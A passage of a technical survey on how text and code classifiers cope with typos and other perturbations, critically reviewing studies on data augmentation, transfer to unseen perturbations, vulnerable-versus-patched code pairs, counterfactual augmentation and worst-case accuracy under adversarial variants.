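Tao and colleagues tested 18 language models from nine families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the next token after clean and noisy text. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and about 0.69 for probabilities with no overlap. Again the models behaved more alike when words were missing (a spread of 2.0%) than when characters were wrong (4.8%). With 10% of characters replaced, the divergence ranged from 0.24 to 0.36 and was highest for the three largest models. Larger models were evidently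 no more robust by this measure, though a shift in the probabilities does not always change the answer.

### Training larger models on noisy text

Tao and colleagues then tested augmentation by training two copies of BERT as sentence-embedding models. For one copy, half of the training pairs consisted of a sentence and a version with random character errors. This lowered the decay rate from 8.4 to 6.2. At 10% character noise, the share of the clean score that the model kept rose from 52% to 59%, so augmentation recovered seven of the 48 percentage points lost to noise. The augmented model scored slightly lower on clean text. In the CANINE comparison, reading characters instead of subwords made a bigger difference, without any noisy training data.

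Further training the top layers of language models on text with character errors reduced the average divergence at 10% character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. Training on text with missing words also reduced it to 0.17, so some of the gain may have come from the additional training and not from the particular noise. A comparison with equally long training on clean text would have helped to test this. The two averages cover nine and six models.

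The most useful test for classification compared two models fine-tuned on clean data with the same models fine-tuned on partly noisy data. It used AG News, which contains news articles on four topics, and SST-2, which contains favourable and unfavourable sentences from film reviews. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding character noise to the training data.

| Model and task | Clean | 5% noise | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
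|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, SST-2 | 0 | +1 | +5 | +2 | +6 | +19 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, AG News | −4 | −5 | −3 | −6 | −5 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, SST-2 | −3 | −2 | −2 | −5 | −3 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, AG News | +1 | −3 | +2 | +6 | +5 | +13 |

Tao and colleagues emphasise the first and last rows, and write that clean accuracy stayed within a point of the baseline. Their own figures contradict this for the two middle rows, where augmentation lowered accuracy at every noise rate up to 20%. Averaged over the four rows, augmentation changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.8 points at noise rates up to 20%, and by +10.5 points at 30%. At 30% noise, more than four fifths of five-letter words contain an error, and few real messages have that many. The individual figures also fluctuate. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 76% on clean news,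 78% at 5% noise, 76% at 10% and 78% at 15%.

That model shows one reason for the poor results. It lost nothing on AG News up to 20% noise, so augmentation had nothing to repair and could only do harm. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned already trained language models on noisy text. The gain depended on how often 10% noise had left a model's most likely next token unchanged before the fine-tuning. Models whose token stayed the same more than 60% of the time gained nothing, while those below 50% gained 7 to 16 points. Fine-tuning with a learning rate ten times higher destroyed nearly all accuracy on the actual task.

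However, a large loss from noise does not guarantee a large gain from augmentation. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 11 points on SST-2 at 10% noise, and augmentation made it slightly worse. In a short sentence from a review, random letters may destroy the only adjective that reveals the opinion, and training cannot recover it.

### Does augmentation work better on some perturbations?

Zhang and colleagues used their random-label test in 2021 to look for a more general rule. They suspected that perturbations do the most harm, and augmentation helps the most, when a model can easily detect the perturbation. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and the older TextRNN on 50,000 texts from each of three collections: film reviews, Yelp reviews and pairs of Quora questions.

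Zhang and colleagues measured how easily a model learns to predict a random label from an alteration. They altered a share $p$ of the training texts labelled 1, with eight values of $p$ from 0.1% to 100%. The score is the model's accuracy on altered versions of the test texts labelled 1, minus its accuracy on the unaltered versions. For example, a model that gives the label 1 to 90% of the altered texts and 40% of the unaltered ones scores 0.5. The interesting differences are at low values of $p$, where a model sees few altered texts, so they summarized each curve of score against $p$ as the area under it on a logarithmic scale of $p$. The table shows averages over the four models, with higher numbers for alterations that are easier to detect.

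| Perturbation | Example | Film reviews | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits for letters | quiet → qui3t | 2.07 | 1.74 |
| Look-alike letters | rare → ràre | 1.93 | 1.65 |
| Abbreviations and slang | was → wuz | 1.79 | 1.11 |
| Random capitals | quiet → quiEt | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Keyboard slips | rare → rarw | 1.58 | 0.81 |
| Doubled punctuation | today. → today.. | 1.50 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled words | today be would | 1.42 | 1.31 |
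| Misplaced spaces | then and → thenand | 1.36 | 0.60 |

Digits and look-alike letters probably come first because they change the tokens most. Misplaced spaces and doubled punctuation change them less, and both may already have appeared in the models' pretraining data.

Next, the researchers trained the models on the real labels, with and without altered copies, and tested them on altered texts. They compared the results for every pair of model and perturbation, 32 pairs per collection. Yelp had only 28 because they left out doubled punctuation, which its reviewers often use anyway ("awesome!!").

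| Rank correlation of detectability with | Film reviews | Yelp | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy caused by the perturbation | −0.64 | −0.82 | −0.70 |
| Gain in accuracy from augmentation | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Augmentation recovered more points against the easily detected perturbations, but classifiers had also lost more points to these, so there was more to recover. Zhang and colleagues reply that detectability causes both the harm and the gain. They haven't shown that it causes either, so they are assuming part of what is in dispute.

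Their definitions allow a rough check. Let $A_0$ be accuracy on clean text, $A_1$ accuracy on altered text after ordinary training, and $A_2$ accuracy on altered text after augmentation. Then

$$\text{harm} = A_0 - A_1, \qquad \text{gain} = A_2 - A_1 .$$

If augmentation restored accuracy completely in every case, so that $A_2 = A_0$, the gain would equal the harm, and its correlations with detectability would be 0.64, 0.82 and 0.70. The observed correlations are 0.76, 0.85 and 0.75, so room for improvement could account for most of the pattern. The remaining differences are in the direction that Zhang and colleagues expected, but they are small for about 30 pairs. Harm and gain also share the term $A_1$, so chance variation in $A_1$ moves both in the same direction.

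A better measure would be the share of lost accuracy that augmentation restores. If one perturbation lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% and augmentation brings it back to 88%, while another lowers it from 90% to 85% and augmentation brings it back to 89.7%, the gains are 28 and 4.7 points, but augmentation restored about 93% of the loss in both cases. Zhang and colleagues did not analyse their results this way, so their results show where augmentation recovers the most points but not whether it works better on detectable perturbations. Knowing where it recovers the most points is still useful to developers, because it suggests measuring the harm from each perturbation and augmenting against the worst.

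### Random typos and real misspellings

A test with computer-generated typos is useful only if it helps predict how a model handles the mistakes people make. The two best-known studies on this question are about translation, and at first sight they contradict each other. Both measured translation quality with BLEU, a 0-to-100 score of overlap with a human translation.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and from the writing of language learners. In transcripts of talks, they replaced every word for which they had a misspelling, which came to 40% of the words in the German test set. The table shows results for translation from German with a network that builds its words from characters.

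| Training text | BLEU, clean | BLEU, real misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 14.0 |
| Keyboard slips | 32.9 | 13.9 |
| Scrambled letters and keyboard slips | 32.0 | 15.6 |
| Real misspellings | 25.8 | 34.6 |
| All three kinds | 31.3 | 31.6 |

Training on keyboard slips raised BLEU on text with keyboard slips from 6.4 to 33.3 but did not help with real misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the German errors to find out why. About a third were spellings by sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were missing letters, neither of which their programs produced.

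The score of 34.6 for training on real misspellings probably overstates the network's robustness. The German list covered only 1,344 words, with 2.5 misspellings each on average, and the same list supplied the errors for training and testing, so the network could memorize many of them. Since the program replaced every word it could, the training text also rarely contained those words spelt correctly, which may be why the network did so much worse on clean text.

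Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, had more success with artificial typos. They left 60% of the words unchanged and split the rest equally among random deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps, generating new errors each time a sentence appeared in training. They tested on real misspellings from similar sources, at the highest rate their lists of misspellings allowed.

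| Source language | Words misspelt | Clean test, before → after | Misspelt test, before → after | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39% | 34.2 → 33.5 | 12.5 → 23.3 | 50% |
| French | 54% | 39.6 → 39.9 | 11.5 → 19.4 | 28% |
| Czech | 25% | 27.5 → 27.1 | 16.6 → 18.9 | 21% |

At low rates the benefit nearly disappears. With 2.4% of German words misspelt, augmentation raised BLEU only from 32.7 to 33.0.

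The choice of errors explains part of the difference between the two studies. In German, training with deletions alone raised BLEU on misspelt text from 12.5 to 17.4, insertions alone to 15.0 and swaps alone to 14.0, while substitutions alone lowered it to 12.0. Taking deletions out of the full mixture lowered BLEU by more than eight points. Belinkov and Bisk had used neither deletions nor insertions, and missing letters made up a third of the real errors they examined. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions also help the network handle letters that are not where it expects them. It is harder to explain why leaving substitutions out of the mixture lowered BLEU by three points when they did not help alone. Belinkov and Bisk also used one fixed noisy copy of the training text and altered far more of its words than Karpukhin and colleagues did.

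Informal writing is difficult for reasons besides typos. On Reddit posts, the same augmentation raised BLEU by half a point in one direction of translation and lowered it by half a point in the other. According to Karpukhin and colleagues, these posts have fairly few spelling errors but many new words, slang terms and shortened forms, such as French "catho" for "catholique". *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) imitated social media noise more directly and recovered part of the loss.

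More recent work suggests that random typos exaggerate the damage real ones do, at least on some tasks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that imitates typing. It uses each language's keyboard layout, puts more errors into long words and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. Survey participants judged about 10 of 15 English sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with random ones. The researchers then gave a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model text in four languages, with 40% typos from three sources.

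| Source of typos | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 48.8 | 26.0 |
| Wikipedia corrections | 50.2 | 36.2 |
| Imitated typing | 49.3 | 42.7 |

The source made hardly any difference on the first task, a form of classification, but mattered a great deal for mathematics. Part of the high score for imitated typing may be due to the program leaving numbers intact, which helps in arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models also handle human-like typos better because their training text contained similar ones.

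### How well large models already tolerate typos

If text from the internet already contains many typos, training on a great deal of it is a kind of augmentation. This seems to work fairly well for classification. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters in up to 12 languages. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another about as well as they did without typos. Even with seven typos for every ten words, the OLMo models, which were trained mostly on English, lost less than 10 points. The models lost more on mathematics, where the average for Qwen fell from about 40 to 27 at the highest typo rate. More worked examples in the prompt raised the scores but did not reduce the loss from typos.

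Larger models in the study were often more robust, but not always. With one typo for every ten words, the relative loss over all tasks was 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model and 3.7% for the largest, but 5.7% for both the smallest and the largest Qwen model. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found a steadier trend in models built for quick decisions. With 20% character typos, a model with 0.8 billion parameters changed 16.0% of its decisions, one with 4 billion changed 8.0%, and one with 9 billion changed 6.0%. The effect also depended on the type of text. The smallest model changed at most 3% of its decisions on patient descriptions with many overlapping clues, but 28% on sentence pairs where small structural differences decide the answer. *LANTERN* (2026), by contrast, reports that under noise Microsoft's Phi-4 lost 9.8% on a set of reasoning problems,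 while some smaller models improved slightly.

Differences between models of similar size can be larger than any of these trends. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models identified what users wanted in 500 requests to a voice assistant. Typos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.3 points and that of the other competitive models by between 6.9 and 26. Its predecessor, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, was the most accurate model on clean requests but lost nearly nine times as much. The typos came from a single random draw, so the exact figures could shift, but accuracy on clean requests was clearly a poor guide to robustness.

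Some weaknesses remain in much larger models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the 2024 model GPT-4o on 100 school mathematics problems. Reasoning step by step, it solved 90% of them as written and 70% when letters were swapped at a rate of 0.1. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) studied Korean, where each written syllable combines two or more letters. Errors in single letters consistently reduced accuracy more than missing spaces did, both for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters.

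## Whether protection transfers to kinds of variation not used in training

Most of the experiments so far used the same kind of program to alter the training copies and the test strings. Real writers and programmers also produce variation that a developer never put into the training data. A cross-test measures whether augmentation also protects against this variation.

### The cross-test

Let $f$ be a classifier trained in the ordinary way, and let $f_A$ be one trained on data that a program altered with perturbation $A$. For a different perturbation $B$, the cross-test compares four scores.

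| Classifier | Test strings | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | Unaltered | Starting point |
| $f$ | Altered with $B$ | Harm without augmentation |
| $f_B$ | Altered with $B$ | Effect of matching augmentation |
| $f_A$ | Altered with $B$ | Effect of mismatched augmentation |

Protection transfers from $A$ to $B$ if $f_A$ does better than $f$ on strings altered with $B$. Belinkov and Bisk tested this in translation and found that training on keyboard slips did not help with real misspellings. A milder test changes only the amount of noise. Sajad U P's phishing filter, trained at 10% noise, still worked at 20%. The same test also works for variants that an attack program finds by search, with one attack used in training and another in the test.

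### Eleven rewrites of program code

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, ran the most thorough test of whether protection transfers. They fine-tuned six models pretrained on large amounts of code, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on two datasets to predict whether a single function contains a security flaw. They measured accuracy on CodeXGLUE, which has about 26,400 C functions, 46% of them vulnerable, and F1 on VulDeePecker, where about 29% of the samples are vulnerable.

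Ten of their 11 transformations make one specific change each. They rename the function or its parameters, reorder the parameters, insert or remove comments, add white space, insert code that never runs, move the body into a separate function, paste other code into a comment, or define an extra function and call it. The eleventh applies one of these ten at random. Here is a made-up example of the extra function:

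```c
int last(int *a, int n) {
    return a[n];
}
```

```c
void helper(void) { }

int last(int *a, int n) {
    helper();
    return a[n];
}
```

If the array has $n$ entries, both versions read one place past its end, so the correct label is "vulnerable" for both.

Risse and Böhme transformed every function in the training set, so the classifier $f_A$ was trained only on altered functions. Most developers instead keep the originals and add altered copies. The table shows accuracy on unaltered CodeXGLUE functions after ordinary training, and how many percentage points lower accuracy was on altered functions.

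| Model | Unaltered | Ordinary training | Same transformation in training | Different transformation in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | −4.3 | −1.1 | −5.0 |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | −2.2 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | −3.4 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| PLBart | 63.3% | −2.1 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| Average | 65.7% | −2.5 | −0.7 | −3.2 |

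Augmenting the training data with the same kind of variation as the test data recovered most of the lost performance for five of the six models. Augmenting it with a different kind recovered none of it and left every model slightly worse than ordinary training did.

The effects differ widely between transformations, which the averages do not show. Extra white space, new names and missing comments lowered the ordinary models' scores by about a point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered them by 2.3 to 10.6 points, and adding the extra function lowered them by 1.8 to 18.1.

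### What the percentages are taken of

Risse and Böhme report that, on CodeXGLUE, matching augmentation restored 69.0% of the lost accuracy, while mismatched augmentation made the loss 30.2% larger. Both figures are averages of the six models' individual percentages. With matching augmentation, for example, UniXcoder regained 3.2 of the 4.3 points it had lost, or 74%, while CoTexT regained 0.8 of 2.2, or 36%. Because the original losses were small, the 30.2% increase amounts to about 0.7 points of accuracy.

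For VulDeePecker, Risse and Böhme report that matching augmentation restored 66.2% of the lost F1 and that mismatched augmentation increased the loss by 77.5%, from 4.3 to 5.9 points on average. Their figures for the individual models give roughly 62% and 91% by the same method, and rounding can't explain all of the second discrepancy. CoTexT strongly affects the average increase because its loss grew from 0.6 to 2.0 points, or by more than 200%. GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa lost slightly less with mismatched training than with ordinary training. The lack of useful transfer is therefore much better established than the extra harm from mismatched augmentation.

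Some of the extra harm may come from lower clean accuracy rather than lower robustness. Every loss in the table is measured against the ordinary model on unaltered code, so it includes any clean accuracy that $f_A$ lost by training only on altered functions. Risse and Böhme also compared each mismatched model with its own accuracy on unaltered code, and by that measure the transformations did about as much damage as they did to ordinary models. This suggests that mismatched training mostly lowered clean accuracy and had little effect on sensitivity to new transformations.

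Later studies confirm that such rewrites can lower a detector's performance. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) used four other transformations, such as converting one kind of loop into another, and most models lost some performance. *LLMxCPG* (2025) took one transformation from each of Risse and Böhme's categories and found that its detector's robustness varied with the dataset. Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, reused transformation programs from earlier publications and found that some of them changed what the code does. The 16 correct ones were used to create several versions of each function, but combining a detector's predictions on those versions did not raise accuracy. None of these studies trained on one transformation and tested on another, so the evidence on whether protection transfers between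 code transformations still comes mainly from Risse and Böhme.

### Learning to ignore one clue

Risse and Böhme explain the result as overfitting to the particular irrelevant features that a transformation introduces. The classifier learns to ignore one kind of change without learning to ignore the whole class it belongs to.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a detector uses three clues. One is a missing bounds check, which makes a function vulnerable. The other two, the order of the parameters and the absence of extra functions, only correlate with the label in the training data. Each clue equals $+1$ for vulnerable functions and $-1$ for safe ones, plus independent random noise with variance 1. A linear detector does best by weighting all three equally. Their sum has mean $\pm 3$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{3}$, so the detector is right with probability $\Phi(3/\sqrt{3})$,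 or 95.8%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a transformation replaces one irrelevant clue with pure noise, the mean drops to $\pm 2$ and accuracy to 87.6%.

| Training functions | Unaltered | Extra function added | Parameters reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Extra function added to all | 92.1% | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| Extra function added to half, parameters reordered in half | 94.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

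Training with the extra function makes that clue useless, so the detector ignores it and relies more on the other two. One of those is the order of the parameters, so reordering them now does more damage than before. The example exaggerates the effect, and its detector becomes more sensitive to the other change, which apparently did not happen with Risse and Böhme's models. But the pattern of results is the same, in that performance recovers on the matching test and falls further on the mismatched one.

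The three clues have nothing in common, so the detector has no general rule to learn. Real perturbations often share a feature. For instance, two ways of inserting comments may use the same comment markers, and a network that learns to skip everything between the markers is protected against both. Risse and Böhme point to an earlier example from Henkel and colleagues, who trained on names chosen to mislead a model and saw better performance on randomly chosen names.

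Even training on counterexamples, in which a misleading feature does not go with its usual label, may not prevent errors. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) simulated such training and found that, with fewer than 100,000 counterexamples, the models still misclassified strings that contained only the relevant feature.

### More kinds of perturbation in training

A network should be more likely to learn a general rule from a mixture of perturbations than from a single one. Risse and Böhme tested this by leaving out one transformation at a time. They altered each training function with a random choice from the other nine single transformations, then tested on the one left out. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, more than a single mismatched transformation did but less than the matching one. They had expected this because their set contains closely related transformations,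 such as different ways of adding comments. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a near match in the mixture rather than from variety itself.

The translation experiments of Karpukhin and colleagues are clearer evidence that training on varied typos helps, because the test used real misspellings. On misspelt German, training on a mixture of four kinds of random typo helped more than twice as much as training on the best single kind, though most of the benefit depended on including deletions.

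Harel-Canada and colleagues argue that label-preserving operations limit variety too much. One of their label-changing operations joins two texts on different topics and gives the result a mixed label in proportion to the texts' lengths. They trained BERT on several kinds of augmented data and then ran existing attack programs against it. Robustness improved in 12 configurations, 11 of which involved label-changing operations. That is only slightly more than the 9 or 10 expected if all the methods were equally good, because eight of the ten augmentation methods involved such operations.

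For program code, *LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation* (2025) found that combining newly generated vulnerable functions with rewritten existing ones worked best. However, it measured general performance rather than transfer to transformations not used in training.

### Vulnerable functions and their patches

A classifier can also fail by giving the same label to two strings that need different ones. Risse and Böhme collected 13,100 vulnerable functions and the fixed version of each. The two versions usually look almost the same, so a detector that relies on irrelevant features should have trouble telling them apart.

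| Training data | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, vulnerable and patched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| Vulnerable and patched pairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

The figures are averages over the six models. A model that always gave both versions the same label would score 50%, so a score of 43.4% means that the models labelled about 13 more pairs in every 100 backwards than correctly. It isn't clear why. Training on pairs improved the models' performance on pairs but made them worse on the ordinary test. The labels are also noisy. Risse and Böhme manually checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable and found that only 68 definitely were.

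Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) themselves pointed out a deeper problem with the test in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. They found that for over 90% of functions in popular datasets, deciding whether the function is vulnerable requires seeing the code that calls it. One of their examples is a function that divides by a number it receives from its caller and crashes if that number is zero. If every caller checks the number first, there is no flaw, but a classifier that sees only the function has to guess. A simple model that used only word counts scored about as well as the advanced detectors. A classifier that can't tell a function from its patched version therefore doesn't always lack robustness, because the function alone may not contain enough information to decide.

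Newer and larger models also have trouble with such pairs. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on pairs from six collections. The models judged both versions correctly in 6% to 25% of pairs, and in 8% to 15% of those from Risse and Böhme's collection. Flipping a coin for each function would get 25%. But the models rarely got a pair backwards. On the largest collection, GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs, was right about both in 11%, and reversed them in 2%. Across 68 models, the verdicts depended mostly on the text that the two versions share. The models saw each function on its own, so the scores don't measure how well they find flaws when they can read and run the whole program.

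Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained a simple linear classifier on the internal activations of six open models. On pairs of similar length, it ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. Ranking two versions is easier than judging one alone, and the linear classifier's scores track code that patches add, such as a new check. Still, the result suggests that the models' activations contain information about the differences between versions that is not reflected in their verdicts.

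Fine-tuning on ordinary data may make this worse. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five language models with about seven to eight billion parameters to separate vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones. The models then flagged 94% to 95% of patched functions as vulnerable. Under seven meaning-preserving transformations, their F1 scores fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points.

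When the same models learned to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, they became more stable, with F1 mostly falling by little more than a point. They also became more cautious, flagging only 40% to 65% of patched functions but missing many more real flaws. They were no better at telling the flawed and patched versions of a function apart, as their accuracy on pairs dropped from about 58% to between 52% and 55%.

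### Edits that change the correct label

A patch is a small edit that changes the correct label. Researchers have trained text classifiers on such edits, a method called counterfactual augmentation. Unlike ordinary augmentation, which discourages a classifier from reacting to changes that don't affect the label, this method teaches it to react to those that do.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to rewrite film reviews to express the opposite opinion, without unnecessary changes. One editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and 3 stars to 8. Each revision took about five minutes. When an editor makes a negative review of a horror film positive, the word "horror" usually stays, so it appears with both labels and no longer helps to predict them. The classifier then has to use the words that the editors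 changed.

The table compares 3,400 original reviews with 1,700 originals plus their 1,700 revisions. The linear model uses only word frequencies.

| Model and training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| Linear model, originals and revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT, originals and revisions | 88.5% | 95.1% |

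The same group of editors wrote the training and test revisions, so the revised reviews are a matched test. Results on text from other sources are more informative about transfer. Training with revisions raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter messages and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five models and these three sources, revisions improved accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons.

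The method did not do as well on natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 8,300 sentence pairs, most of them the revisions that Kaushik's team had collected. On a dataset with more varied text, this model did no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The revisions helped somewhat as additional data, since the model trained on them beat one trained only on the 1,700 originals. But when a test added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to each second sentence, the model trained with revisions did worse than both other models.

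One likely reason is that the set with revisions was less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. Huang, Liu and Bowman see no obvious value in paying people for such edits as training data if writing a new example costs about as much as editing an old one.

### Cross-tests with label-changing edits

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, looked for the cause by sorting the revisions by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa on either 700 originals and 700 revisions of a single type or 1,400 ordinary examples, then tested each model on revisions of four types. The columns show accuracy on each type.

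| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Numbers changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on the same type of edit used in testing again helped, but training on a different type usually did worse than training without revisions. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation changes by 14 points. Phrase replacement transferred best, probably because it is a broad category that includes many of the simpler edits. Transfer was much better on a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, where training on word replacements raised accuracy on all four other types by 2 to 12 points.

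Joshi and He proved in a linear model like the three-clue detector that incomplete edits can be worse than none. Suppose two of the detector's clues are real and one is irrelevant. If editors reverse both real clues but not the irrelevant one, the classifier learns to ignore the irrelevant clue and reaches 92.1% accuracy. If they reverse only the first real clue, the second appears equally often with both labels, so it looks irrelevant too. The classifier then uses only the first clue and gets 84.1%. A classifier trained without edits would get 87.6%, even when the irrelevant clue was no longer correlated with the label.

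As Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on the more varied collection rose. The benefit of revised examples over ordinary data disappeared above about 2,000 examples, perhaps because additional revisions mostly repeated familiar edits while additional ordinary examples brought new clues. The benefit also depended on the model. Using the full set of revisions instead of ordinary data changed BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the noise, and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

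Editors can also introduce misleading clues. Many created a contradiction by adding "not" or "no", so negation words became an even stronger sign of contradiction than in the original data. On pairs where a negation word did not signal a contradiction, accuracy was about eight points lower after training with the revisions than without them.

Language models can write more varied edits at lower cost. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a model make larger changes to film reviews while steering it towards the opposite opinion. Training on the edited reviews improved accuracy on reviews from the same source and from others, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits. *SALAD* (2025) gives a language model more guidance by first measuring which parts of speech a classifier needs for the correct label, then telling the language model which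 words of those types to change.

With generated edits, the developer also has to check that each edit changed the correct label. If an edit fails, a review may still be negative but be labeled positive, and the classifier then trains on two nearly identical texts with opposite labels. In its augmentation experiment, *Truth or Twist?* (2025) used other models to label each edited text instead of assuming that the edit had worked, then trained BERT on 500 originals and the newly labeled edits. The labeling models can also rely on misleading clues, and their mistakes would then train the classifier to use the same clues that the edits were meant to remove.

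## Variants chosen to defeat the classifier

The cross-tests used strings altered without regard to their effect on the classifier. A spammer, however, can try many variants of a message and send the one that gets through, so the filter has to classify all of them correctly. Worst-case accuracy measures this, and it can be very low even when accuracy under random variation is very high.

### One failure in a thousand

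A string of 50 letters has up to 2,576 one-edit variants. Suppose a classifier fails on each of them with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others. Its accuracy under random variation is then 99.9%. The probability that it is right on every variant of a given string is

$$(1-0.001)^{2576} \approx e^{-2.58} \approx 0.076,$$

so its worst-case accuracy is only about 8%. Cutting the failure rate to 0.01% would add less than a tenth of a point to the first figure but raise the second to 77%. With two edits there are about three million variants, and the failure rate would have to be about one in four million for half of all strings to survive.

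Variants that damage the same word often produce similar tokens, so they tend to fail together. Failures also cluster in short reviews, which are more fragile than long emails. This clustering usually makes worst-case accuracy higher than it would be if failures were independent, because many failures fall on strings that the classifier already gets wrong under another variant. Classifiers with the same average accuracy can therefore have very different worst-case accuracy.

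| How the failures are distributed | Accuracy under random variation | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three failing variants for every string | 99.9% | 0% |
| Independently, at a rate of 0.1% | 99.9% | 8% |
| 2% of variants for one string in 20, none for the rest | 99.9% | 95% |
| Every variant for one string in 1,000, none for the rest | 99.9% | 99.9% |

In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of accuracy for RoBERTa on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each sentence, they made at least 100 variants with typos at each of several strengths.

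| Strength of the typos | Average over the variants | Right on every variant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.1 | 84.5% | 13.5% |
| 0.2 | 73.5% | 2.1% |

At the lowest strength, the classifier was right on all 100 variants for 35.5% of sentences and wrong on at least one variant for the rest. If failures were independent, fewer than 1% of sentences would have had no errors, so the failures cluster heavily in some sentences. The 100 variants are a small sample of the possible ones, so the true worst-case accuracy is probably lower than 35.5%.

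Augmentation covers very little of this space. If a network trains for 30 passes with a fresh copy of each string every time, it trains on 30 variants per string, or one in 100,000 of the two-edit variants. If three of a string's one-edit variants fool the classifier, the chance that 30 random one-edit copies include any of them is about 3%. Augmentation can therefore remove such failures only if the network generalizes from the other copies.

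### How a search finds a failing variant

An attacker doesn't need to try three million variants. Most search programs first work out which words matter to the classifier and then alter those. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, describe a common way to rank the words. The program hides each word $w_i$ of a text $S$ in turn and records how far the classifier's score $o_y$ for the correct label $y$ falls:

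$$I_{w_i} = o_y(S) - o_y(S \setminus w_i).$$

If the score for "favourable" is 3.0, and hiding "riveting" lowers it to 0.5 while hiding "director" lowers it to 2.9, the two words' influences are 2.5 and 0.1. The program then tries replacements or misspellings for "riveting" and keeps the one that lowers the score most. If the label has not changed, it moves to the next word in the ranking. Ranking the words of a 20-word sentence takes about 20 runs of the classifier.

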